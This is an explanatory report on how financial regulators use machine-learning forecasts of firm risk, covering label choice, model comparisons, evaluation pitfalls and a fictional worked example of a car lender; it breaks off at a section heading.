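# Predictive supervision by financial regulators: how machine-learning forecasts of firm risk change supervisory decisions

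## What financial supervisors do and where forecasts enter

Financial supervision is the continuing oversight of banks, insurers, lenders, brokers and other authorised firms by a public authority. Supervisors read what firms report, examine some firms closely, judge their condition and press them to change. This work is separate from writing rules and punishing firms that break them, though the same authority often does all three. In predictive supervision, the authority also uses a statistical model trained on past firms' records to estimate which of today's firms are likely to fail, run into distress or mistreat their customers. Supervisors use those estimates to decide where to look and how soon.

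Forecasting tools are one kind of supervisory technology, or SupTech, the data and software tools that regulators use in their own work. Much SupTech does no forecasting and instead collects the returns that firms file, checks them for errors, draws charts or summarises documents. SupTech does not include a bank's own use of AI, for example to decide who gets a loan, because there the supervisor is inspecting the bank's model rather than relying on its own.

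### Solvency and conduct

Prudential supervisors assess whether a firm can absorb losses and pay what it owes. They look at its capital (the owners' money, which takes losses first) and its liquidity (cash, and assets it can sell quickly). Conduct supervisors assess how the firm treats customers and behaves in markets, including whether it sells unsuitable products or delays handling complaints.

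The UK splits prudential and conduct supervision between two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, monitors the solvency of around 1,500 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises the conduct of those firms, and handles both conduct and prudential supervision for nearly all others. The FCA says it currently supervises around 35,500 firms for conduct and 34,000 prudentially.

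Both concerns arise when a firm collapses while holding its customers' money. Still, the prudential aim in the FCA's *Our approach to supervision* (2024) is to avoid disorderly failure, not all failure. The FCA asks every firm for a credible wind-down plan because some "will inevitably fail". A firm's failure and the harm it causes are therefore different events, and forecasters must choose which to predict.

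### Returns, examinations and ratings

Supervisors learn about firms mainly through off-site analysis and on-site examination. Off-site analysis starts from regulatory returns, standard forms on which firms report items such as their balance sheets, losses and complaints, often every quarter. Analysts calculate ratios, compare each firm with its peers and follow up anything unusual. The FCA also uses purchased data, whistleblowers' reports, consumer feedback and tips from other agencies. In on-site examinations, staff visit firms to read loan files, test controls and question managers. Off-site analysis takes little staff time per firm and covers every firm, but it depends on what firms choose to report and how honestly. Examiners can find what a return leaves out, but each examination takes days or weeks of skilled staff time.

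Many authorities summarize their conclusions in a supervisory rating. US bank examiners use CAMELS (capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk). They grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious danger). In the euro area, the European Central Bank and national supervisors use the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP) to score a bank from 1 to 4 on its business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital, and its risks to liquidity and funding. The result helps set how much extra capital the bank must hold.

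A rating is a person's judgement of a firm's condition at the time of the review, and it goes out of date. Most US banks get a full examination every 12 to 18 months, so a bank that was comfortably rated 2 in spring may no longer merit that rating by winter. The early American forecasting models were a response to this problem.

### Why supervisors have to choose

Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik describe an older, compliance-based style of supervision in which the authority mainly penalises breaches after they happen. Risk-based supervision tries to find and fix dangerous exposures beforehand, and puts most effort where the danger is greatest. The World Bank's *AI for risk based supervision* (2025) calls this approach the "gold standard". *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a brief from CGAP, a research body housed at the World Bank, reports that most authorities in emerging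 and developing economies have adopted risk-based supervision, but only a few have changed their working practices and skills to match.

Limited staffing influences the choice as much as doctrine does. In *Showing our workings*, a speech she gave as the FCA's deputy chief executive, Pritchard (2026) said the FCA had around 5,500 staff and regulated over 35,000 firms. That is more than six firms per employee, counting the employees who write rules, vet applicants, prosecute offenders and run the computers. She expected another 60,000 businesses to come under the FCA's remit in the coming years, with no increase in headcount.

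In a "Dear CEO" letter to the heads of regulated firms, the FCA (2025) described close and continuing supervision of the 60 to 70 largest firms. For the rest, which it counted as about 38,000 at the time, it monitored harm by theme and responded when harm occurred. It supervises most firms in portfolios, groups with a common business model, and many of them will rarely hear from a supervisor individually.

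Forecasts have the most to offer in supervising small firms, because a small lender among tens of thousands might need a risk score to get noticed, while a large bank already has its own supervisory team. Risk-based supervision weighs both how likely a firm is to fail and how much damage its failure would do. A model that estimates only the chance of failure doesn't show how many customers would lose money, so supervisors have to assess that separately.

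### How a classifier turns records into scores

Most of the forecasts in question come from a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into groups from examples whose group is already known. (The technical name is supervised learning, which has nothing to do with financial supervision.)

An early warning system is a model that flags firms likely to get into trouble within a stated period. Suppose an authority wants to know which lenders will fail within a year. Its analysts take ten years of old returns and label each firm in each year with the outcome the model is to predict: 1 if the firm failed in the following twelve months, 0 if it did not. A training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, and the analysts then test it on firms they kept out of the training data. The finished model uses a firm's return for this quarter to produce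 a risk score, often a number between 0 and 1 that people read as a probability. Somebody sets a threshold, and the system flags firms that score above it.

Three quantities describe how useful the flags are. The base rate is the share of all firms that have the outcome in the period. Recall is the share of troubled firms that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged firms that are troubled.

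People tend to underrate how far the base rate governs precision. Take 10,000 firms of which 100 will fail, a base rate of 1%. A model with 80% recall flags 80 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy firms, that adds 495 false alarms. Supervisors now have 575 names, and only 80 of them, about 14%, belong there. Now let the same model, with the same error rates, loose on a sector where 5% of firms fail. It flags 400 troubled firms and 475 healthy ones, and precision rises to 46%. In symbols, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a false-alarm rate *f* among healthy firms:

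precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Since failure and serious misconduct are rare, *b* is usually small, and even a good model flags mostly healthy firms. Lowering the threshold catches more of the troubled firms but usually raises the share of flagged firms that are healthy. Accuracy is not a useful measure either, because in the first example a model that never flagged any firm would be right about 99% of them.

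### From bank failures to likely rule-breakers

US bank regulators were doing a version of this long before the term SupTech came into use. In the 1970s they began using computers to screen the ratios in banks' returns. In the 1990s the Federal Reserve adopted two regression models. One estimated the rating examiners would give a bank based on its latest figures, and the other estimated the chance that the bank would fail or nearly exhaust its capital within two years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, built its own model to identify banks that looked sound but were likely to receive a poor rating. Examiners used the outputs to schedule earlier visits or decide what to look at. Machine learning has since widened the range of methods and data, but the purpose is much the same.

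The FCA's ambition differed in that it wanted to predict conduct. Professional Adviser's *FCA eyes machine learning in a bid to become a 'robo-regulator'* reported an early statement of this aim by Richard Monks, then the FCA's acting director of strategy, at a conference of wealth managers and financial advisers. Under the plan, as the magazine described it, the regulator could use AI to identify the firms and individuals most likely to break rules before they did so. Monks spoke of a "very small number of firms" that do outsized damage to trust in the market. That is a fair description of the problem, and the formula above shows why such a small number makes prediction difficult. Misconduct also tends to be harder to observe than bank failure, because a firm that cheats its customers enters the records only if someone catches it.

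Progress since then has been gradual. In announcing its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA still described its tools for identifying key risks earlier as being in testing, and said people would remain central to decisions. According to Pritchard, by July 2026 the FCA had proactively found nearly 40% of the matters in its supervisory caseload, up from 28% a year before. She credited a combination of intelligence, data and contact with firms, so forecasts may explain part of the rise, but how much is unknown.

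### How many authorities use what

Wellington and Resch (2025), in *How financial regulators are using technology to protect consumers*, cite the *State of SupTech Report 2025* for a count of 197 authorities in 140 countries with at least one live SupTech tool, up from 54 authorities in 2022. Some of that growth must come from wider coverage. According to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, the 2025 report pools four years of answers from 312 authorities. Only 148 of them took part in the 2025 round, so the 197 cannot all come from that year's survey. CGAP, citing the same report, says that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging and developing economies use SupTech. The highlights of CGAP's brief give these as rates of *AI-powered* SupTech, but the body of the text makes clear that they cover SupTech of any kind, including portals for uploading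 returns.

Some authorities have also deployed tools that they do not depend on. Prenio (2024), in *Peering through the hype*, surveyed 32 authorities for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. Of these, 72% had at least one tool they considered successfully deployed, but only 53% had one that had become critical, meaning that staff could not carry out some part of supervision without it. The respondents belong to a network of the authorities most active in SupTech, so the proportion elsewhere is probably lower. Authorities mostly judged success by whether people used the tool, and few judged it by the number of supervisory problems the tool had found.

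The survey category closest to firm-risk forecasting is financial risk assessment. Fewer than half of the authorities with successful tools had one in this category, but almost two thirds of those with critical tools did, or about eleven of all 32 authorities. Such tools seem hard to build but valued once they work. The category also covers more than forecasting. One critical tool that Prenio describes detects errors by finding loans that small lenders have put in the wrong risk class. Another is much closer to forecasting: a risk-rating system that an authority uses to allocate its staff.

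A third case shows how easily survey counts can mislead. One authority runs an early warning system with four parts: a model that predicts risks from regulatory returns, a program that searches the web for signs of trouble, another that maps links between related firms, and a document analyser that picks out submissions in need of review. Supervisors of investment funds use the system daily, but mainly for the document analyser. A survey would count this authority as having a working early warning system, but would not show whether the system's forecasts change many decisions.

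Most of the recent growth in supervisors' use of AI is in language software. In a 2026 benchmark of 35 institutions, about three in four used AI for supervision, up from 24.2% the year before, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption*. The most common use was summarising text. Funcas' *¿Una supervisión artificial?* (2026) reproduces similar findings from the World Bank's 2025 survey of authorities in emerging and developing economies, where 74% used AI for drafting and summarising and 59% for analysing data. CGAP reports that none of the African authorities in that survey had yet deployed AI-powered tools in core supervision.

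Generative AI, the kind that produces text, is less central to supervisors' work than these percentages suggest. *Starting with the basics* (Prenio, 2025) reports that 32 of 42 authorities were experimenting with, developing or using it. Twelve were already using it, mostly for basic work on documents, and only one had an application that staff needed to complete a supervisory process. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global with the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions, report a similar split from the 2025 SupTech survey, in which 16% of authorities were running pilots, 16% had limited deployment and 2% had sustained use.

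One catalogue lists 390 SupTech products, of which 304 involve AI of some kind, including older predictive models. Of the AI products, 61% are in use and 39% are prototypes or proofs of concept. The AI tools are most concentrated in predictive risk analytics and text processing. Forecasting is therefore an established use of SupTech, but supervisors do not yet use many of the tools that authorities announce.

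In October 2026 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, raised the possibility of using AI agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, with difficult judgements left to specialists, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026). The Mills Review has proposed a broader role for agents, in which they would monitor firms and prepare supervisory work for human approval.

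### One firm from return to remedy

Marlow Street Finance is a fictional lender that makes car loans to 9,000 people in the north of England. Suppose its supervisor runs a model like the one described above.

In April the firm files its quarterly return. Loans in arrears have risen from 6% to 11% of the total, complaints have doubled and cash is down. The model has these facts only because officials decided years earlier to collect them on the form. An analyst makes a smaller decision, whether the 11% is real or a typing error. She calls the firm and learns that the figure is correct.

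The model gives Marlow Street a score of 0.31, up from 0.08 in January. That is above the threshold of 0.25, so the firm is flagged. Nobody has assessed this particular firm yet, but the flag depends on general choices managers made earlier. They chose to predict failure within twelve months rather than, say, mistreatment of borrowers, and they set the threshold at 0.25 largely because it flags about as many firms as the team can investigate.

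The flag goes to the supervisor responsible for car lenders, who decides whether to examine the lender. He knows that Marlow Street bought a batch of old loans from a competitor in February, which could explain the arrears, and he could override the flag. But the complaints bother him because they come from new customers, so he asks for an examination.

Two examiners spend a week at the firm. They choose sixty loan files to review and judge what the files show. In nineteen of them, they find that staff skipped the check on whether the borrower could afford the repayments. The model had no data on affordability checks, and its forecast did not indicate the problem.

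A senior supervisor now decides what to do about it. Under the powers that the FCA describes, she can invite the firm to sign a voluntary requirement, for example to take no new business until it has fixed the problem. If the firm refuses, she can impose a requirement. She could also send the case to enforcement or accept the firm's promise to do better. Marlow Street signs the voluntary requirement, stops lending for four months and retrains its staff.

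A year later the firm is still in business, and an official has to record the outcome for the next version of the model. Under the definition the managers chose, the label is 0, for no failure. It would be 0 whether the firm was never in danger or the examination saved it.

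## Choosing an outcome and building the forecast

The official who recorded a 0 for Marlow Street Finance applied a rule that managers had written before the model existed to define the label. Under a different rule, the same lender could have a different label. If the label records failure, Marlow Street is a 0 because it did not fail. If the label records a lowered supervisory rating, it is probably a 1, because its examiners found missing affordability checks. If the label records misconduct, the result depends on whether the authority logs a voluntary requirement as misconduct, which some might do and others would not.

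### What to predict

Failure is the clearest label. *Failing Banks* (2025) covers American banks from 1863 to 2024 and labels a report 1 if the bank fails within a set number of years of filing it. Few countries have had enough failures to build a similar dataset. *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (Suss and Treitel, 2019), a Bank of England working paper, counted distressed mergers, state bailouts and emergency capital injections as well as bankruptcies among British banks and building societies, and still found only 21 cases since 2001. Counting only bankruptcies and liquidations would have left out RBS and HBOS, two of the largest British casualties of the 2008 crisis.

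A model trained on failures also learns to recognise banks that are already close to failure, but supervisors would rather step in much earlier. Suss and Treitel therefore based their label on supervisors' own opinions. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks at the time, scored each bank's overall risk on a ten-point scale, and they labelled a bank as distressed in any quarter when it scored 8 or more. Their data contained 3,181 quarterly observations of 170 firms between 2006 and 2012, and 56.7% of the observations were labelled as distressed.

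More than half the sector counted as distressed, which is odd for an early warning system. The banks were in trouble, but supervision had also become stricter. Critics called the FSA's approach before the crisis "light touch", and after the run on Northern Rock in 2007 it hired and retrained staff and became more intrusive. A bank with the same balance sheet might well have scored lower in 2006 than in 2010, and a model trained on both years cannot distinguish a weaker bank from a stricter supervisor. The overall score also included judgements about harm to consumers and financial crime, because the FSA supervised conduct as well as solvency, so a high score did not always mean that a bank was financially weak.

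Because past supervisors may have misjudged risk, Suss and Treitel checked individual cases and found that the FSA already had Northern Rock in the high-risk range when the run began. They also compared the scores with the Z-score, a standard measure of how far a bank's returns would have to fall to wipe out its capital. The correlation was in the expected direction, but only −0.24. Such a weak correlation could mean that supervisors saw things the Z-score misses or that they were wrong.

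Supervisory ratings remain an attractive outcome to forecast because they match what supervisors do. *Supervisory bank risk early warning modeling*, a US study, recommends ratings models especially for small banks, because a 2018 law reduced their reporting and made their examinations less frequent. *Approaching European Supervisory Risk Assessment with SupTech* (Guerra, Castelli and Côrte-Real, 2022), a Portuguese study, uses the four-level scores, from low to high risk, in the quantitative part of the euro-area supervisory review. Four levels preserve more information than a yes-or-no label, and a move from level 2 to level 3 may justify a call to the bank long before anyone fears it will fail.

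Malikkidou and Strohbach (2025), in *Predicting Bank Distress in Europe*, a staff paper of the European Banking Authority (EBA), found a way to avoid both opinions and the wait for failures. They label a large bank as distressed in any quarter when it comes close to a regulatory limit. Any one of three conditions is enough:

- its best-quality capital is no more than 0.5 percentage points above the level that supervisors require and recommend;
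- its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, is within 1 point of the 3% minimum;
- its liquid assets are within 25 points of the 100% minimum, which is what it would need to survive thirty days of heavy withdrawals.

By this definition 455 of 3,298 bank-quarters, or 13.8%, were in distress.

The label is calculated by a formula, so it is consistent from bank to bank. But the researchers set the cut-offs near the 5th percentile of banks' observed headroom, so about one observation in twenty counts as distressed on each measure, however sound the sector is. European banks' average capital ratio rose from 14.9% to 16.6% over the period. Capital is also expensive, so banks manage it down towards a target, and some of the "distressed" banks may have kept their headroom small on purpose. They might still deserve a supervisor's attention, but a high score from this model does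 not imply a high chance of collapse.

Recorded misconduct is the least reliable label, because misconduct is recorded only if someone investigates. Firms that nobody examined get the same label, 0, as honest firms (the selective labels problem). A model trained on such records may learn which firms the authority used to investigate. US brokers are a partial exception, since their disciplinary histories are public.

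The choice of label can reverse a ranking. A lender that earns high profits by selling unsuitable loans may have plenty of capital and look among the safest in a model that predicts failure, while a scrupulous lender with thin margins looks risky. Even a small change in a label's definition can change which predictors a model uses. When Malikkidou and Strohbach widened their cut-offs from the 5th to the 10th percentile, their procedure selected 42 predictors instead of 33 and kept only half of the original ones. It dropped both macroeconomic predictors, and most of the additions were measures of loan quality.

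### Inputs from returns, the economy and text

Most inputs come from returns that firms already file. Suss and Treitel started with 55 candidate inputs, drawn from earlier research and suggestions by specialists at the Bank, and kept 31 after removing those that duplicated others or had too many gaps. Twenty-six described the bank, such as its capital, loan losses, profits, liquidity and growth. The other five described the British economy, such as unemployment and average real earnings. Some of the bank ratios used each firm's confidential capital requirement, which an outside forecaster would not have.

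The EBA researchers started with a larger set of 7,058 candidate variables, which they created by taking each indicator as a level, as a change over the quarter and as a change over the year, at several dates. They first dropped 5,864 because of missing data, and further filters left 33. They then kept only observations with a value for all 33, which cut the sample from 176 banks to 108. An authority that built its system this way could not score a bank whose return lacked any of these values unless analysts estimated them.

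Guerra and colleagues filled missing values with the median for each item. Their data began with 82,576 columns, and for credit risk they kept 2,608 as inputs for 9,262 observations. With so many inputs, a flexible model can memorise individual banks.

Returns usually arrive quarterly and describe the past, so supervisors have also tried using text. The Banco de España lists text as one of three sources for its supervisory tools, alongside confidential returns and its register of individual loans. The text includes banks' own assessments of whether they have enough capital and liquidity.

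News needs a lot of cleaning before it can be turned into a number. The slides for *Cassandra*, a system that European Central Bank supervisors designed to forecast bank distress from financial news, describe the steps. A program keeps only the longest of any set of near-identical headlines. Pattern rules then filter out headlines that mention a bank but carry no news about its health, such as a notice of an earnings call or a report that UBS analysts have raised their price target for Microsoft. Several programs score the tone of each remaining headline. Some use fixed dictionaries of good and bad words, and others are neural networks, which learn patterns from examples. The scores can then be used in the forecast alongside capital and liquidity ratios.

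Alonso, Azqueta-Gavaldón and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering financial supervision*, used text differently in an experiment at the Banco de España. They measured sentiment about individual Spanish corporations, looked for anomalies (unusual changes in tone), and used network analysis to look for risks that could spread across the system. This approach doesn't need labelled outcomes, which is useful when failures are scarce. But an anomaly may not indicate distress. A company might attract a burst of hostile coverage because of a strike or an unpopular chairman and still pay its debts. The abstract includes no error rates, so readers can't tell from it how many anomalies preceded real distress.

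The newest text tools use large language models, but not always to assess individual firms. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes SPOT, a system-wide measure that researchers built by using these models to search financial news for events that might trigger a crisis. The researchers think similar methods could work on supervisory documents and company disclosures, which would bring the methods closer to forecasting trouble at a particular firm.

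### How far ahead to look

The forecast horizon is the gap between the date of the inputs and the date of the outcome. If a model uses last quarter's return to predict next quarter's distress, its inputs are recent, but supervisors have little time to schedule an examination, let alone repair a bank. Suss and Treitel therefore used a four-quarter gap in their main model. Malikkidou and Strohbach used inputs between four and eight quarters old.

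They also tried gaps of two, three and six quarters. Macroeconomic inputs entered the model only at gaps of four quarters or more, and became more important as the gap grew. At longer gaps, logistic regression and the neural network identified fewer distressed banks, while the random forest's performance declined less. In the UK study, the random forest had a statistically clear lead at one quarter and in the main one-year test, but tied for first at two quarters, three quarters and two years.

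The Portuguese paper states no forecast horizon. It proposes the model as an early warning system, but the results measure how well the model can reproduce a risk assessment from the bank's data. This is a different and easier task than predicting next year's assessment, though it could still save analysts time or expose an inconsistent score.

### Regressions and trees

Logistic regression has been the standard method for decades. It gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1:

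log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is an input, such as the capital ratio, and the training procedure chooses α and the βs. Supervisors can read the weights directly, but an extra point of capital changes the left-hand side by the same amount for every bank, in a boom or a slump. An analyst who thinks capital matters more in a slump has to add that to the equation by hand.

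A decision tree finds such combinations by itself. It splits the data in two at the point that best separates distressed from healthy banks, then splits each part again. In Suss and Treitel's example, the tree first splits observations by whether British average real earnings grew by more than 4%. If they did, it predicts no distress for a bank whose core capital ratio is above 9.8%. A single tree is easy to read but unstable, because changing a few banks in the training data can change the splits.

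A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the data and with a random choice of inputs at each split. A bank's risk score is the share of trees that classify it as distressed, so 300 out of 500 gives a score of 0.6. Boosted trees are grown one after another, each one fitted to reduce the errors of those before it. XGBoost, which the Portuguese researchers used, is a popular version. Both methods usually do well on tables of financial ratios, but hundreds of trees are too many to follow by eye.

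### Rare outcomes and two measures of success

Recall and precision depend on where someone sets the threshold, so researchers also use measures that need none. The most common is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen distressed bank a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves:

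Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast for case *i* and *y*ᵢ is the label, 0 or 1. Lower is better, and a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.

Rare outcomes make training harder because a model can match most labels by calling nearly every bank healthy. Analysts can resample the data to raise the share of distressed cases by discarding healthy cases (undersampling), duplicating distressed ones (oversampling) or creating artificial distressed cases that resemble the real ones (SMOTE).

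Malikkidou and Strohbach tried all three and found a large effect on recall. Undersampling raised the share of distress cases that their random forest identified in the first test set from 40% to 88%. They conclude that resampling significantly improves a model's ability to identify distress. This is true at a fixed threshold, but the gain looks less impressive alongside their other results. The share of healthy banks that the forest classified correctly fell from 97% to 80%, and its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.90. For logistic regression, recall rose from 39% to 81% while the AUC stayed at 0.83.

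After undersampling, the models ranked banks about as well as before, but the number of banks scoring above the threshold changed. Lowering the threshold would have had much the same effect without discarding data. Undersampling also made the probabilities less accurate, raising the forest's Brier score from 0.080 to 0.143, because a model trained on equal numbers of distressed and healthy banks greatly overestimates how common distress is. Supervisors can still use the scores to rank banks, but to read a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of distress, they need to correct the scores afterwards or train the model on the original mix.

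### Testing on later years

Serious studies test their models on data not used in training. The usual shortcut is to hold out a random fifth of the records. With bank data, this overstates the model's accuracy because the same bank appears quarter after quarter. Its June return may be in the training set and its September return in the test set, with nearly the same figures and the same label. A flexible model can then score well by recognising the bank, a problem statisticians call data leakage.

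Suss and Treitel held out whole banks and whole quarters at once. They divided the banks into five groups and the quarters into five groups, then tested each model on every pairing, using training data that included neither the banks nor the quarters being tested. They repeated this ten times with new divisions, which produced 250 performance estimates per model. The design is careful, but it still lets a model train on data from 2011 and then "predict" 2008, whereas a supervisor making a forecast has only past data.

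They therefore ran a second test in time order, training the models on eight quarters and forecasting the next four in each of 15 successive windows. Performance fell substantially, which the researchers attribute to smaller training samples and an average gap of 18 points between the share of distressed banks in the training and test periods. The random forest still outperformed the other individual models, but its lead over boosted trees was no longer statistically clear. The small samples are partly a result of the experiment's design, but supervisors also face such a gap whenever the economy turns.

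The EBA paper used both kinds of test. Its "in-time" test used a random fifth of the records from 2017 to mid-2022, so it had the leakage problem. Its "out-of-time" test used the five quarters from July 2022 to September 2023, which is much closer to real use but still slightly generous. A forecast of distress in the third quarter of 2022 would have used data from a year earlier, but the model was trained on outcomes up to mid-2022, some of which would not have been known when the forecast was made.

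*Failing Banks* follows a stricter procedure. Starting after the first ten years of data, it re-estimates the model each year using all the data up to that year and none from later, then forecasts the failures that follow. A long history makes this possible, and six or seven years of European data provide much less to work with.

In the Portuguese tests, the researchers split the records at random, and the paper describes choosing the inputs before the split. If they worked in that order, the test records influenced which inputs the model received. Malikkidou and Strohbach avoided this by selecting inputs from the training data alone.

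### How far machine learning beat simpler models

| Study | Sample | Label | Horizon | Best model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suss and Treitel | 170 UK banks and building societies, 2006–2012 | Supervisors' risk score of 8 or more out of 10 | One year | Random forest; a combination of all six models did slightly better | Forest missed 16.7% of distressed cases and flagged 33.6% of healthy ones; logistic regression 20.0% and 33.2% |
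| Malikkidou and Strohbach | 108 large European banks, 2017–2023 | Thin headroom over capital, leverage or liquidity limits | At least one year | Random forest | In later quarters, forest missed 14% of distressed cases and flagged 11% of healthy ones; logistic regression 29% and 16% |
| Alonso and colleagues | Text about Spanish corporations | None; a search for anomalies | None given in the abstract | None named in the abstract | None given in the abstract |
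| Guerra and colleagues | Portuguese banks, 2014–2021; 9,262 records for credit risk | Four-level supervisory risk scores | None stated | XGBoost on most risks | Tree models scored 87% to 94% on F1; logistic regression just under 70% on credit risk |

The random forest performed best in both the British and the EBA study, but by a modest margin. In the British study, at a threshold of 0.5, the forest missed about 17 of every 100 distressed cases and logistic regression missed 20, with almost the same rate of false alarms. At a threshold of 0.25, the forest missed only 2 in 100, against 7 for the regression, but it wrongly flagged 73% of healthy cases, against 56%. Combining all six models raised the AUC by a further 1.7 percentage points.

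Interpreting those error rates also requires the base rate of distress. In the British sample, where more than half the observations were distressed, about three-quarters of the flags at the 0.5 threshold would be correct. If the same error rates held in a calm year with 5% of banks in distress, about 12% of the flags would be correct.

In the EBA paper, the random forest's lead over logistic regression was much smaller on later quarters than on randomly chosen records. The forest's AUC was 0.90 against 0.83 on the random records, and 0.93 against 0.91 on the later quarters. Logistic regression came second on this measure, ahead of both boosted trees and the neural network.

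The published percentages for the later period correspond to 14 distress cases among 430 observations. The forest flagged 12 of the 14 and raised 46 false alarms, while logistic regression flagged 10 and raised 65. Fewer false alarms would help any busy team, but a difference of two cases in recall could easily be luck. The 14 cases are bank-quarters, and since the period lasted five quarters, they could come from as few as three banks. Precision was 21% for the forest and 13% for the regression. Both had higher precision on the random test set, at 48% and 39%, mostly because distress was more common there.

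The paper's check on its wider definition of distress is also inconclusive, because the table of in-time results for the 10th-percentile label exactly repeats the figures for the 5th-percentile label, presumably by mistake.

The Portuguese results show the widest margin. On credit risk, the tree models beat logistic regression by roughly 20 points on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. But random splits favour models that can memorise banks, and the task had no stated time gap. Some of the margin may still be legitimate, because the official scores may depend partly on fixed cut-offs in financial ratios, which tree models are well suited to recovering. An automated search for the best model ran for more than two and a half days on credit risk and came third.

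Newer work has not changed these findings much. *Enhancing Bankruptcy Prediction of Banks through Advanced Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) uses data from commercial and rural banks and recommends combining a random forest with a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups. That fits the British result, in which a combination of models did slightly better than the forest alone. *Early Detection of Pension-Sponsor Distress from Public Filings* (2026) extends the approach to companies that sponsor pension schemes. A demonstration tool for Latin American pension supervisors uses the same method, but runs on illustrative data.

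Tree models therefore look like a sensible default for this kind of data, but the evidence that they have a large advantage comes mainly from the easier tests. An authority that has a good logistic regression with clean inputs may gain more from better data than from a new algorithm. None of the four studies in the table predicts misconduct, so they offer little support for the FCA's hope of spotting likely rule-breakers.

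### Explaining a score

A supervisor who receives a high score will want to know why. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the difference between a firm's score and the average score among the model's inputs. Suppose the average car lender scores 0.10, Marlow Street scores 0.31, and the model uses only arrears and complaints. The model would give Marlow Street 0.20 based on arrears alone and 0.14 based on complaints alone.

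Adding arrears first raises the score by 0.10. Adding them second, after complaints, raises it by 0.17. The Shapley value for arrears is the average of the two, 0.135. The same calculation gives 0.075 for complaints, and together they account for the whole gap of 0.21. With *n* inputs the method averages over every possible order:

φₖ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* ∪ {*k*}) − *f*(*S*) ]

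The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes input *k*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's output given only the inputs in *S*. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so in practice analysts estimate the values from a sample of them.

Averaging the size of these values over many banks gives a rough picture of what drives a model. The leading inputs in the EBA's random forest were plausible ones, including the interest banks pay on deposits, the gap between their lending and deposit rates for companies, and equity as a share of the balance sheet. The most important input in the British forest was growth in average real earnings across the UK, and five of the top seven inputs described the economy.

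Average earnings have the same value for every British bank in a given quarter, so on their own they cannot rank one bank above another. They can help predict a bad year, and the forest can combine them with a bank's own ratios. An AUC calculated across several quarters reflects how well a model separates crisis quarters from calm ones, as well as weak banks from strong ones. A supervisor choosing between banks this quarter needs the second ability, which an AUC calculated separately for each quarter would measure better.

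Shapley values explain how the model produces its forecast and may reveal little about what makes a bank riskier. In the British logistic regression, rising unemployment was associated with lower odds of distress a year later, and a higher core capital ratio with higher odds. These associations don't show that a bank would be safer with less capital, because the inputs overlap, the sample covers one crisis, and supervisors may have demanded more capital from banks they already distrusted. Suss and Treitel note that a linear model makes it much easier to work out how a change in capital would alter the forecast, but the bank's actual risk might respond differently.

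### What a backtest leaves open

All the error figures above come from backtests, in which researchers run a model over past data and compare its forecasts with recorded outcomes. In a blog post about their research, Suss and Treitel acknowledge that their data covered only the turbulent years from 2006 to 2012 and included no direct information on a bank's management, governance or culture. More data could fix those problems, but a backtest would have other limits even with perfect data, because it includes forecasts and outcomes but not supervisors' responses to the forecasts.

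The British and EBA studies leave open whether supervisors would have learned anything new from the models. A bank close to its capital limit this year is likely to be close to it next year, and its supervisor can already see that. Neither study compares its models with the simplest baseline, a forecast that this year's weak banks will also be next year's. A model could have excellent recall and still flag only banks that supervisors already know are weak. A useful measure would be how many distressed banks the model caught that supervisors had missed, and how much earlier it caught them.

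A backtest also cannot establish whether anyone would have acted on the forecast. Malikkidou and Strohbach give missed cases three times the weight of false alarms in their preferred measure, on the grounds that a flag only triggers a closer look. This is reasonable if analysts have time for that look and can recognise a false alarm. In the later test period, their forest raised 58 flags, of which 46 were wrong. After a few months of false alarms at that rate, some supervisors would investigate the next flagged firm thoroughly and others would give it only a quick look.

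Past supervision also shaped the outcomes. Suss and Treitel point out that regulators often deal with a weak bank before the public hears of it. If an old model had flagged such a bank, a backtest that used failure as the outcome would count the flag as a false alarm. Government help has the same effect on a larger scale. During the pandemic, public support protected European banks from much of the economic shock, and central bank funding helped raise their liquidity. A warning from 2019 might have been right about a bank's weakness and still have been counted as an error.

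The largest gap in the evidence is whether intervening would have helped. Both papers suggest that supervisors could use the forecasts to intervene early, but neither has data on interventions. Ranking banks by risk would send examiners to the bank with the highest score, even though it may be too weak to save and a bank with a middling score might recover if examiners pressed it once about its funding. To find out which visits help, an authority would have to compare banks that were visited with similar banks that were not.

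## Turning risk scores into a list of firms to examine

The managers set a threshold of 0.25, which flagged Marlow Street Finance. They could instead have ranked every lender by score and examined as many as staffing allowed, starting with the highest, or combined each score with the firm's size and the harm it might do. These methods can send examiners to quite different firms, even with the same model and staff.

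### Thresholds and capacity

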